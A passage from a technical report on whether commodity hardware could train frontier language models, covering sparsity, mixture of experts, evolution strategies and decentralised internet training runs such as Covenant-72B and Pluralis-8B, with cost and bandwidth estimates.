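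Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia pushed sparsity furthest, by training models from scratch with ReLU and a mild penalty on activations. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 units in a layer (about 0.5%) were active for an average token, with essentially no loss of accuracy on benchmarks. Language models can therefore be as sparse as SLIDE's networks, at least at this size.

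### What a batch does to sparsity

The CPU and GPU speedups above are for one token at a time. With more tokens, the chip needs the weights of every unit that any of them activates. If each token activates a fraction s of the units independently, the chance that none of B tokens activates a given unit is (1 − s)^B. The batch therefore touches a fraction

1 − (1 − s)^B

of the units. On average, sB tokens activate each unit. The results for s = 0.5% are:

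| Tokens in the batch | Share of units touched | Average tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 0.08 |
| 256 | 72% | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 5,000 |

Real tokens do not activate units independently, because some units are used often and others rarely. *Deja Vu* (2023), which SLIDE's Anshumali Shrivastava co-wrote, found that the number of active units grows more slowly than the batch and attributed this to a few units accounting for much of the activity. Growth would also slow if tokens activated units independently, because they would increasingly hit units that others had already activated, so slower growth alone is weak evidence. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a better test. In one matrix of Llama 2 7B, the program could skip about 60% of the weights for a single input and about 38% for a batch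 of four at the same error. If the four inputs were independent, it could skip only 0.6⁴ = 13%. The comparison is loose, because the method ranks units by their average activation over the batch and drops some that a single input would have kept.

Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) found in *Polar Sparsity* that the first layers of OPT-66B, a ReLU model from Meta, activate under 1% of their units per token and stay sparse even in large batches, while deeper layers approach dense computation. They gained more from attention, where each text in a batch has its own stored data. The program can skip the less important parts of attention for each text separately, so the saving doesn't shrink as users are added. Generation became up to 2.2 times as fast.

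In training, a chip running a sparse model has to read practically every weight, even if tokens activate some units far more often than others. A batch contains a million tokens or more, so even a unit that only one token in 100,000 activates gets about ten tokens per batch.

At first sight, this is good news for efficiency, because 5,000 tokens share each unit's weights. But consider a program that collects the 5,000 tokens for one unit. It reads the unit's weights once, then reads 5,000 token vectors of the same length and uses each of them for a single inner product. To use both weights and tokens many times, it needs m tokens that all activate the same n units. With vectors of length d and 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic intensity is then

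2mnd / 2(md + nd + mn) = 1 / (1/m + 1/n + 1/d) FLOP per byte

When units are processed one at a time (n = 1), the chip does at most 1 operation per byte read from memory, however many tokens there are. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, and the Xeon 6980P needs 427. Fast on-chip memory helps if it still holds the same token vectors when the next unit needs them. Otherwise, the program has to find large groups of tokens that use the same large groups of units, and the calculation for each such pairing is a dense matrix product.

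Cetin and colleagues measured how much of the saving from sparsity remains in training. They wrote their own GPU software for sparse layers and trained with batches of a million tokens on eight H100s. The table compares their sparse models with dense ones.

| Parameters | Change in training speed | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.5% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | +7.1% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
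| 1.5 billion | +11.6% | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | +21.9% | 49.1% | 48.8% |

These are small gains for skipping more than 99% of the units. The feed-forward layer requires nine matrix products per training step (three for each matrix), and only the one that computes the gates has to stay dense. If these layers do two thirds of the arithmetic, skipping the other eight products should make training about 2.5 times as fast. Part of the best result also comes from using less memory rather than doing less arithmetic, because the sparse 2-billion-parameter model left room to process more tokens at once. The number of active units varies widely between tokens, and the maximum in a layer is often more than ten times the average. The software therefore handles the tokens with the most active units separately, as dense rows on the GPU's matrix hardware, while the sparse rows run on its slower general-purpose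 cores.

The trend is more encouraging, since the gain rises with each increase in model size. But the largest of these models is small, and nobody knows whether the trend continues to hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts avoids the problem by fixing the groups of units in advance. The developer splits each feed-forward layer into blocks, the experts, and the model activates a whole expert or none of it. One layer works as follows:

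1. A small matrix, the router, gives every expert a score for each token, and the token goes to the few experts with the highest scores.
2. The program sorts the tokens so that all those for the same expert are next to each other.
3. The experts usually sit on different chips, so each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts.
4. Every expert multiplies its weights by the tokens it has received. This is an ordinary dense product, and the software runs the products of several experts together as one grouped matrix multiplication.
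5. The chips send the results back, and the program adds up each token's results, weighted by the router's scores.

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified version, each token uses one of E experts, and every expert does a dense multiplication on b/E of the b tokens in the batch. Besides making room for the weights, step 3 raises intensity by giving each expert more tokens to process at once. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts per token, and each expert has 2,048 units with inputs of length 7,168. If a single GPU processed 8,192 tokens, each expert would get about 256 of them, for an intensity of 221 FLOP per byte, which is too low to use an H100 fully. If 64 GPUs pool their tokens and each holds four experts, an expert gets about 16,384 tokens, and its intensity rises to 1,452. DeepSeek did use 64 GPUs in this way. The arrangement requires a lot of traffic between chips, which DeepSeek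 limited by sending each token to at most four machines.

The router can also send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the other experts mostly idle. Developers therefore adjust the router during training to keep the load even.

The table lists selected large open models from December 2024 to January 2026, with figures from their developers. The fourth column excludes experts that every token uses.

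| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts chosen | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 400 billion | 17 billion | 1 of 128 | Nvidia H100s |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | 718 billion | 39 billion | 8 of 256 | about 6,000 Huawei Ascends |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | Nvidia H800s |
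| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4 of 128 | Nvidia H100s |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 4 of 256 | 2,048 Nvidia B300s |

All six models activate between 3% and 6% of their parameters, and their developers trained them all on AI-specialised chips. The nearest equivalent on CPUs is BaGuaLu, which ran a mixture-of-experts model on a Chinese supercomputer but never trained one to completion.

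The method can run on CPUs, and its memory needs even suit them. At 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory, which would fill 38 B300s but only four Xeons with 3 terabytes each. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas a dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much. At 40% of their peak speed, around 3,600 Xeons could do it in 100 days, and they would cost about $45 million. At the 7% that PyTorch reached on an Intel chip with this model, the cost rises to about $260 million. These figures exclude memory and the heavy traffic between machines. Still, they are far below the $6.9 billion for a run of Grok 4's size, which shows how much the price of a fixed level of capability can fall. The reduction in arithmetic helps GPU owners just as much, so the gap between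 the chips stays the same.

### Two zeros in every four

AI chips can also skip some zeros directly. Since the A100, Nvidia's matrix units have supported 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four neighbouring numbers are non-zero. The chip stores the non-zero numbers and their positions, and does half the multiplications. The doubled speeds in Nvidia's advertising come from this feature.

*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, 2:4 sparse matrix products are about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as dense ones. It estimates that using 2:4 sparsity throughout the feed-forward layers of a 405-billion-parameter model would make training only 1.2 times as fast, because the rest of the model stays dense.

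Forcing zeros on the weights also makes the model worse. Madhyastha and colleagues used soft thresholding, which shrinks the weights in each group of four toward zero by the group's second-smallest magnitude, so that (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.7, −0.3, 0, 0). This is gentler than deleting the two smallest weights, because each weight shrinks smoothly to zero. In a model with a billion parameters, it raised the training loss from 2.758 to 2.784 when applied to one of the two feed-forward matrices and to 2.844 when applied to both. Applying the 2:4 pattern to activations did no measurable harm, since most of them were already zero.

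To exploit those zeros further, Madhyastha and colleagues sorted the units of each layer into clusters, routed every token to some of the clusters, and placed tokens with the same clusters next to each other. This is in effect a small mixture of experts within the layer. It made the affected products about six times as fast but slightly raised the loss. They then reversed this increase by finishing the training with ordinary dense steps.

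The reported overall speedups, at equal quality, are 1.35 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 1.39 for the one with 7 billion. Both are estimates from timings of individual matrix products. The 1.39 figure is also hard to reconcile with the training recipe, which has 10,000 sparse steps followed by 38,000 dense ones. Even if the sparse steps took no time, the overall speedup would be only 1.26 (48,000/38,000). With the reported estimate of a 2.2 speedup for each sparse step, it would be 1.13.

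### How much compute sparsity saves

Dense and sparse models can be compared fairly by how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group, calls the ratio of dense to sparse compute efficiency leverage. It fitted a formula to many small mixture-of-experts models and predicted a leverage of over 7 for a training run of 10²² FLOP with 3.1% of the parameters active. The team then tested the prediction directly, though at a scale far below the frontier, by training a model with 0.85 billion active parameters. It performed about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

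Compute falls much more slowly than the share of active parameters. Leaving 97% of the parameters idle, so that only one in 32 is active, cuts compute by only a factor of seven. If the saving follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.56, and each halving of the active share cuts compute by about a third. The total number of parameters also grows relative to the active ones, and all of them take up memory. A developer therefore runs out of memory, or of bandwidth between chips, before exhausting the possible savings.

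The number of experts each token uses matters too. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that around seven is best in typical settings, based on models with up to 9 billion total parameters. It also found that all tokens should share some experts, ideally 13% to 31% of the active ones.

The advantage of sparse models is less clear at frontier scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* found that their advantage over dense models grows with the compute budget. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not its exponents. Under those conditions, a sparse model is ahead by the same factor at every scale. Both can be right if the first paper's experiments didn't reach those conditions, but the difference matters for a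 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50,000 times larger than the one in the prediction.

Mixture of experts also leaves some finer sparsity unused inside the experts. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the experts in a Qwen3 model tolerate at least as many zeros as dense models do. But when Lomeli and colleagues pushed the experts of a small model to 89% zeros, the loss rose by about 4%, several times the increase in a dense model. They also tried halving the number of experts per token, which made the model slightly worse than the 89% zeros did and produced no zeros inside the experts. The two kinds of sparsity can therefore be combined, but a model with experts seems to have less redundancy left to remove.

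### The hardware lottery

All of these comparisons used hardware and software built for dense matrix products, which may have decided the outcome. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential algorithms by the 1980s but had to wait for GPUs to show what deep networks could do, so how these networks ran on CPUs in 1995 was a poor guide to their potential. In 2012, a team at Google needed 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did similar work with a handful of GPUs.

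There is good evidence that sparse methods face the same handicap today. Cetin and colleagues write that official GPU software for sparse operations is often slower than the dense version, despite doing far less arithmetic, and they blame hardware and software designed around dense computation. Pan and colleagues had to build their own tools to write SLIDE for a gaming GPU. The forms of sparsity that did succeed, mixture of experts and 2:4, are the ones that fit the chips. The failure of fine-grained sparsity on GPUs is therefore weak evidence of how well such networks learn. The small models with 0.5% of their units active are encouraging on that point.

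But even if sparse methods have lost out because of the available hardware, the case for CPUs is much weaker, because the chips that would help sparse methods are specialised too. The formula for arithmetic intensity applies to any processor that calculates faster than its memory can deliver numbers, and the Xeon has to reuse each number even more than the H100 does. A chip that made scattered access efficient would have to keep far more data next to its arithmetic units, and companies have built such chips. Cerebras sells a processor the size of a silicon wafer that can skip individual zeros, and its researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 75% of the weights set to zero. The fastest version of SLIDE also ran on a specialised chip with a reconfigurable dataflow design.

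### Language models without matrix multiplication

In *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove matrix multiplication altogether. They used ternary weights like BitNet's, which need no multiplication, and replaced attention, which multiplies tokens by each other, with a recurrent step that updates a running summary of the text one number at a time. Their largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, scored slightly below an ordinary transformer of the same size. An extrapolation suggested that the new design would catch up at around 10²³ FLOP.

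The largest training run took only about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 300,000 times less than Grok 4, and used eight H100s for about a week. As with BitNet, the savings apply only to running the finished model. In 2025, Abreu and colleagues ran a version with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2, an experimental Intel chip that imitates some features of the brain and is even further from commodity hardware than a GPU. They reported up to three times the throughput of a transformer on a small GPU, for half the energy.

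### Training without backpropagation

Evolution strategies depart more radically by dropping the backward pass. The program makes many copies of the model, adds a different random change to the weights of each, and measures how well each copy does. It then moves the weights towards the changes that worked best. This helps on ordinary chips because the program never computes gradients, so it can use integers throughout and needn't store activations for a backward pass. Machines also need to share little more than each copy's score.

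A score carries very little information. The backward pass gives a gradient for every weight, while a score shows only whether one random combination of changes helped. On average, N random directions capture a fraction N/D of the squared length of a gradient with D numbers. With a billion weights and a million copies, that is 0.1%. Adjusting a trained model seems to require far fewer copies. Qiu and colleagues (2025) improved models of up to 8 billion parameters with only 30 copies at a time, but those models had already learned language through backpropagation.

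Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) took on the harder task of training from scratch in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. If every copy has its own full set of changed weights, the chip can't reuse any of them, and the arithmetic intensity is very low. Their method, EGGROLL, therefore builds each change from two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, a copy computes

x(W + ABᵀ) = xW + (xA)Bᵀ

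All the copies share W, so the program can stack their inputs and compute xW for all of them in one large dense product. The second term differs for each copy but takes very little computation. For billion-parameter models with many copies, this made training about a hundred times as fast as with the plain method.

The language model trained from scratch with EGGROLL in pure integer arithmetic reads text one character at a time and has only a few million parameters, so it demonstrates that the method works but is far from a useful chatbot. It was trained on a data-centre GPU, whose matrix units are particularly fast with 8-bit integers. A Xeon's matrix units also accept 8-bit integers and could run the same arithmetic, but EGGROLL got its speed by turning evolution back into dense matrix multiplication.

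## Communication: training across many machines with slow links

A developer who replaces AI chips with weaker ones needs more chips, and all of them have to exchange results during training. If arithmetic were the only limit, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 64,000 B300s, 552,000 Xeons or 691,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards. The extra traffic mainly adds cost when the chips are in one building, but over home internet connections it would slow ordinary training almost to a halt. New methods have removed much of that obstacle since 2023. However, the largest well-documented run over the internet used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and it ran on data-centre GPUs.

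### More chips, more traffic

Traffic is lowest when each chip gets a cube-shaped share of the work. A chip's arithmetic is then proportional to the cube's volume, and its traffic to the cube's surface area. If k times as many chips share the same work, each does 1/k of the arithmetic, but its traffic falls only to 1/k^(2/3) of its previous level, so total traffic grows by a factor of k^(1/3). The example uses 8.6 Xeons for every B300, which doubles total traffic. Each Xeon needs about a quarter of a B300's link speed, although it does only about a ninth of the arithmetic.

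Failures also become more frequent as chips are added. In ordinary training every step needs results from every chip, so a single failure stops the run. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, 64,000 B300s would have an interruption every 48 minutes and 552,000 Xeons every five and a half minutes. CPUs may be more reliable, since most of Meta's faults were in GPUs or memory.

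### What the chips send each other

Developers divide a training run among chips in several ways, which differ greatly in how much the chips must communicate.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Before each weight update, the groups add up their gradients and share the total. For each number in the gradient, each group has to receive about two numbers, however many groups take part.

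Tensor parallelism splits the individual weight matrices. Each chip gets only part of a result, so the chips must combine their parts after every one or two matrix products. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A chip sends one vector per token to the next stage in the forward pass and receives a gradient of the same length in the backward pass. (Expert parallelism, the arrangement DeepSeek used for its experts, sends similar vectors but at every layer.)

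The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model of training to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. The calculation uses 16 bits for each number.

| Method | When chips exchange data | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | once per batch | 1.6 TB per copy of the model |
| Tensor parallelism | several times per layer | 17 MB per token, per chip |
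| Pipeline parallelism | at each boundary between stages | 66 KB per token, per boundary |

Tensor parallelism moves about 250 times as much data per token as one pipeline boundary, so developers normally keep it inside a server. Pipelining leaves chips idle because later stages have to wait for earlier ones. To reduce this idle time, developers cut the batch into m microbatches and send them through one after another. With S stages, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction (S − 1)/(S − 1 + m) of the time. For seven stages, this is 86% with one microbatch and 9% with sixty.

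Large training runs combine several ways of splitting work across GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the run for Falcon-180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs.

The next table compares the links. The first two rows give Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's example values per GPU, and all speeds are for one direction.

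| Link | Speed (GB/s) | Delay | Time to send 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, inside a server | 300 | about 0.01 ms | 3 ms |
| InfiniBand, between servers | 25 | about 0.005 ms | 40 ms |
| Internet at 200 Mbps | 0.025 | tens of ms | 40 s |
| Typical home upload, 60 Mbps | 0.0075 | tens of ms | 133 s |

A home connection is about 3,000 times slower than a link between servers and 40,000 times slower than NVLink. The difference comes mostly from where the chips are. A room full of Xeons can have the same network as a room full of GPUs; Fugaku and LineShine, for example, have their own fast networks. Inside the server, gaming cards are also limited to their slot connections, which run at 64 GB/s or less.

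### Five thousand years of waiting

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long plain data parallelism would take over home connections. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32-bit gradients. Each participant has to send and receive data for every parameter:

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits / 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In batches of 63 million tokens, that is about 235,000 updates, so synchronisation alone would take over 5,000 years. To finish synchronising in 100 days, the participants would have to cut the traffic by a factor of almost 20,000. If they waited ten minutes per update, they could train a model with about 600 million parameters.

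In a data centre, the same exchange is faster because the links are faster and because each copy of the model is spread over many GPUs, each with its own link. With 64 GPUs per copy and 25 GB/s per link, it takes about 3.4 seconds.

### Exchanging less often

The most effective remedy is to let participants work alone for longer. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, works as follows:

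1. All participants start with the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy on different data for many steps, 500 in the most extreme case.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the participants average these differences.
4. They treat the average as a gradient, use it to update the shared weights, and start the next round from there.

With 500 local steps between exchanges, participants communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. This changes the algorithm, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and their average may be worse than a model trained the ordinary way. In DiLoCo's experiments, 500 local steps caused only a small loss in quality.

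The loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates, from later experiments, that going from one to eight nodes (separate machines or sites) is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes need 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6 times as much compute as centralised training for the same result. This extrapolation is naive, as Epoch AI says, because it extends a trend measured up to eight nodes by another three orders of magnitude. If it holds, training a model equal to Grok 4 across 10,000 nodes would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

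### Sending fewer bits

Participants can also shrink each exchange. Quantisation sends each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic by a factor of four, and going to 4 bits by a factor of eight. Epoch AI gives a factor of two to four, which would be right for a 16-bit starting point. In sparsification, participants send only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both techniques discard information, so most methods add error feedback, in which each participant stores what it left out and adds it to the next update. Small changes in the same direction then accumulate until they are large enough to send.

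SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines all of this with DiLoCo. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so positions make up most of the remaining traffic. A block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports this 146-fold compression.

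For Epoch AI's 5,000-year example, the savings multiply:

| Method | Total reduction | Time spent on exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Full 32-bit gradients after every batch | 1 | 5,300 years |
| 500 local steps | 500 | 11 years |
| 500 local steps, 4 bits | 4,000 | 16 months |
| 500 local steps, 4 bits, largest quarter only | 16,000 | 4 months |

The last row leaves out the bits for positions. Streaming can hide much of the remaining communication time by synchronising one part of the model while training continues. According to Epoch AI, streaming, which was developed for DiLoCo, reduces the necessary bandwidth by a factor of about 100 when combined with 4-bit numbers. In theory, the waiting time in this example could therefore fall from millennia to almost nothing. However, nobody has tested this whole combination on a model of that size, and each method reduces quality somewhat.

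### Splitting the model between homes

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 terabytes, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Offloading to CPU memory would help, but a typical gaming PC doesn't have a terabyte of it.

Pipeline parallelism suits gaming cards better because each card holds only one stage of the model, but it sends data between stages for every token. The company Pluralis built a system for pipeline training, called Agora, and used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters in seven stages. The vectors that pass between stages have 5,120 numbers each, but Pluralis constrained them to a smaller space in which about 51 numbers describe each vector. This reduces the traffic by a factor of 100.

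Without this compression, the cards would be idle most of the time. If the stages are equal in size, each needs about 7.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so an RTX 5090 at 20% of its peak could process 5,700 tokens per second. It would have to upload two vectors per token, one in each pass. At 32 bits per number, a 200 Mbps connection can carry the vectors for only 610 tokens per second, so the card would be idle 90% of the time. With compression, the connection could carry them for 61,000 tokens per second.

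Several machines hold copies of the same stage, and their weights must stay similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of the weights in the background, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. Software on other machines routes the tokens, sends more work to faster cards, and avoids failed cards. In tests on a billion-parameter model, training tolerated speed differences of ten to one. It became noticeably worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

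Larger models should be easier to train this way. Doubling the length of the vectors doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so each card needs half as much bandwidth for the same amount of work. Compression may also improve with size, since a smaller model with vectors of 2,048 numbers needed 40 numbers per token and Pluralis-8B needed only 51. Avraham and colleagues caution that two models are not enough to establish a scaling law. But a larger model needs either more stages, which means more trips over the internet for each token, or larger stages, which take newcomers longer to download.

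Agora's requirements exclude many homes. Participants needed at least 200 Mbps and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds, whereas Epoch AI estimates a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbps. Slower connections made the averaging fail more often in Pluralis's tests.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet because much of the work is generating text. A machine that generates attempts periodically downloads new weights and sends back the text it generates, but it doesn't exchange gradients. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The run used more than 800 nodes, and generation took four times as much compute as the weight updates. The hardware still needs enough memory to hold the model, which takes 64 GB at 16 bits per weight and would completely fill two 32 GB gaming cards.

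### The models trained so far

The table lists the main models trained from scratch over the internet. Compute is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The MMLU scores are from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the models under the same conditions.

| Model | Date | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
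| INTELLECT-1, 10B | 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience, 40B | 2025 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | machines in data centres |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | at least 8 B200s per participant |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² | – | gaming cards and Pluralis's own machines |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 5 × 10²¹ | – | mixed |

The three largest runs all used data-centre hardware. INTELLECT-1 used H100s and Covenant-72B used B200s, while Consilience ran on Psyche, a network whose training nodes are "spread out through data centers", according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. These runs show that AI chips don't have to be in the same building, which matters for regulators, but they are no evidence that other chips can replace AI chips.

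Covenant-72B is the best of these models by a wide margin. On MMLU, it scored slightly higher than K2 (65.5%) and Llama 2 70B (65.6%), two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. It did a little worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage. Training Covenant-72B took about 13% less compute than K2 and 43% less than Llama 2. The comparison is imperfect because the models learned from different data, and Covenant-72B's training ended with a selection of higher-quality text that included instructions and mathematics. Still, a method that badly damaged learning could hardly have produced this result. Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that the standard is an old one, since Meta released Llama 2 in 2023.

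At least 70 different participants helped train Covenant-72B, about 17 per round on average. Anyone with the hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain, and a program checked whether each participant's update improved the model. After every 20 minutes of computing, the participants spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time. Training INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, had required 8.3 minutes of communication after every 38 minutes of computing.

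However, the reported connection speeds seem inconsistent with the 70-second exchange. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With 146-fold compression, each update is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds takes over 4 gigabits per second, more than eight times the stated limit. The numbers would fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would mean fast business connections. At the stated limits, the exchange would take about 12 minutes, and the GPUs would be busy only 62% of the time. The download also grows with the number of participants, because each one fetches every other participant's update, so this set-up would need changes before thousands could join.

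Pluralis-8B is the most relevant run for commodity hardware. It used 330 contributed machines over 40 days, most of them with consumer GPUs on internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing speed as a server with H100s, and the loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

But those 330 machines may have done only a small part of the work. On a public dashboard during the run in May 2026, Pluralis listed itself as the operator of 92% of the computing power. The contributors' 8% was about 2,300 teraFLOP/s, roughly the peak of one B300 or eleven RTX 5090s. The total later rose by about 40%, so their share may have grown. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines throughout. The run shows that gaming cards at home can contribute efficiently to training a language model,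 but not that they can train one by themselves.

The same dashboard showed 20.5% utilisation, about half of the 40% used in the earlier cost calculation. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would need around 1.35 million RTX 5090s instead of 691,000. They would cost $2.7 billion at list price, less than the $3.5 billion for B300s, but would use much more electricity. Cost alone therefore doesn't rule out gaming cards. The harder part would be getting more than a million owners with fast connections to take part for 100 days.

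Pluralis-13B doesn't change this conclusion. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes it as a systems test, and training stopped after 62.4 billion tokens. The main change was that participants passed data directly to each other instead of through central machines.

Two larger projects are harder to assess. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025 over 1 Gbps connections. In the same press release, it disputed Covenant-72B's record and said that it was training the model again in public and would release the weights and test results. A parameter count doesn't show how long a model was trained or how good it is. The second project began after Covenant AI left the network where it had trained its model. The remaining participants planned to train a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3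 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), but there is no finished model to assess yet.

### Whether volunteers could catch up

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, but that developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade. The largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

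Epoch AI used two comparisons to judge how long such growth could last. One was Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of computing would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. This estimate is optimistic, because the volunteers' computers ran separate simulations and hardly had to communicate. A training run would lose some of that speed while machines waited for data from each other, and the less efficient algorithm would waste some of the remaining compute.

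The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose computers and buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centres, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Because Bitcoin miners are paid, Bitcoin is a better model for projects like Covenant-72B than for volunteer projects. But it is a poor precedent for using commodity hardware. Mining moved from CPUs to gaming cards and then to chips built only for mining, because miners with less efficient hardware couldn't compete. Paid AI training would probably also move to specialised hardware, and Covenant-72B already required B200s.

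Growth so far in 2026 has been slower than the trend. At 20 times a year, the record would have risen about tenfold in nine months, but Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and the later Pluralis runs were smaller than both. This is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because one large run could restore the trend. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, so the gap remains about 1,000-fold, or wider if newer frontier models used more compute.

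The gap in computing speed between decentralised networks and frontier data centres may be wider than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the run itself, which is around 4,000 times slower. Epoch AI's estimate that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times also fits the lower figure better, since Folding@home was about 35 times as fast as that figure but only 2.7 times as fast as the higher one.

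### Limits inside the data centre

Even fast networks eventually limit training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that three-month training runs on H100s can be efficient only up to roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. In their detailed simulation, the limit for dense models is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the H100, 3 × 10²⁸ on the A100 and 3 × 10²⁷ on the older V100. The A100's limit is higher than the H100's because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its memory and links.

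A server with slow memory needs more tokens at once to stay busy, as in the roofline model, and one with slow links needs a larger piece of the weight matrix. Larger pieces mean that fewer servers can share a batch. Bigger batches would help, but beyond a certain size they reduce the loss very little more per step. When weights don't fit in the chips' fast internal memory, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas for a dense model reduce to

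largest efficient run ∝ (link speed)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴

If a server is k times slower in all three respects, the largest efficient run shrinks by a factor of k², so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. The table applies the formula to servers with commodity chips, using the specifications from earlier sections and assuming 100 layers and a batch of four million tokens, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do.

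| Server | Network link (Gbps) | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 3,200 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 8 RTX 5090s | 400 | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 Xeon 6980Ps | 400 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 Xeon 6980Ps | 100 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

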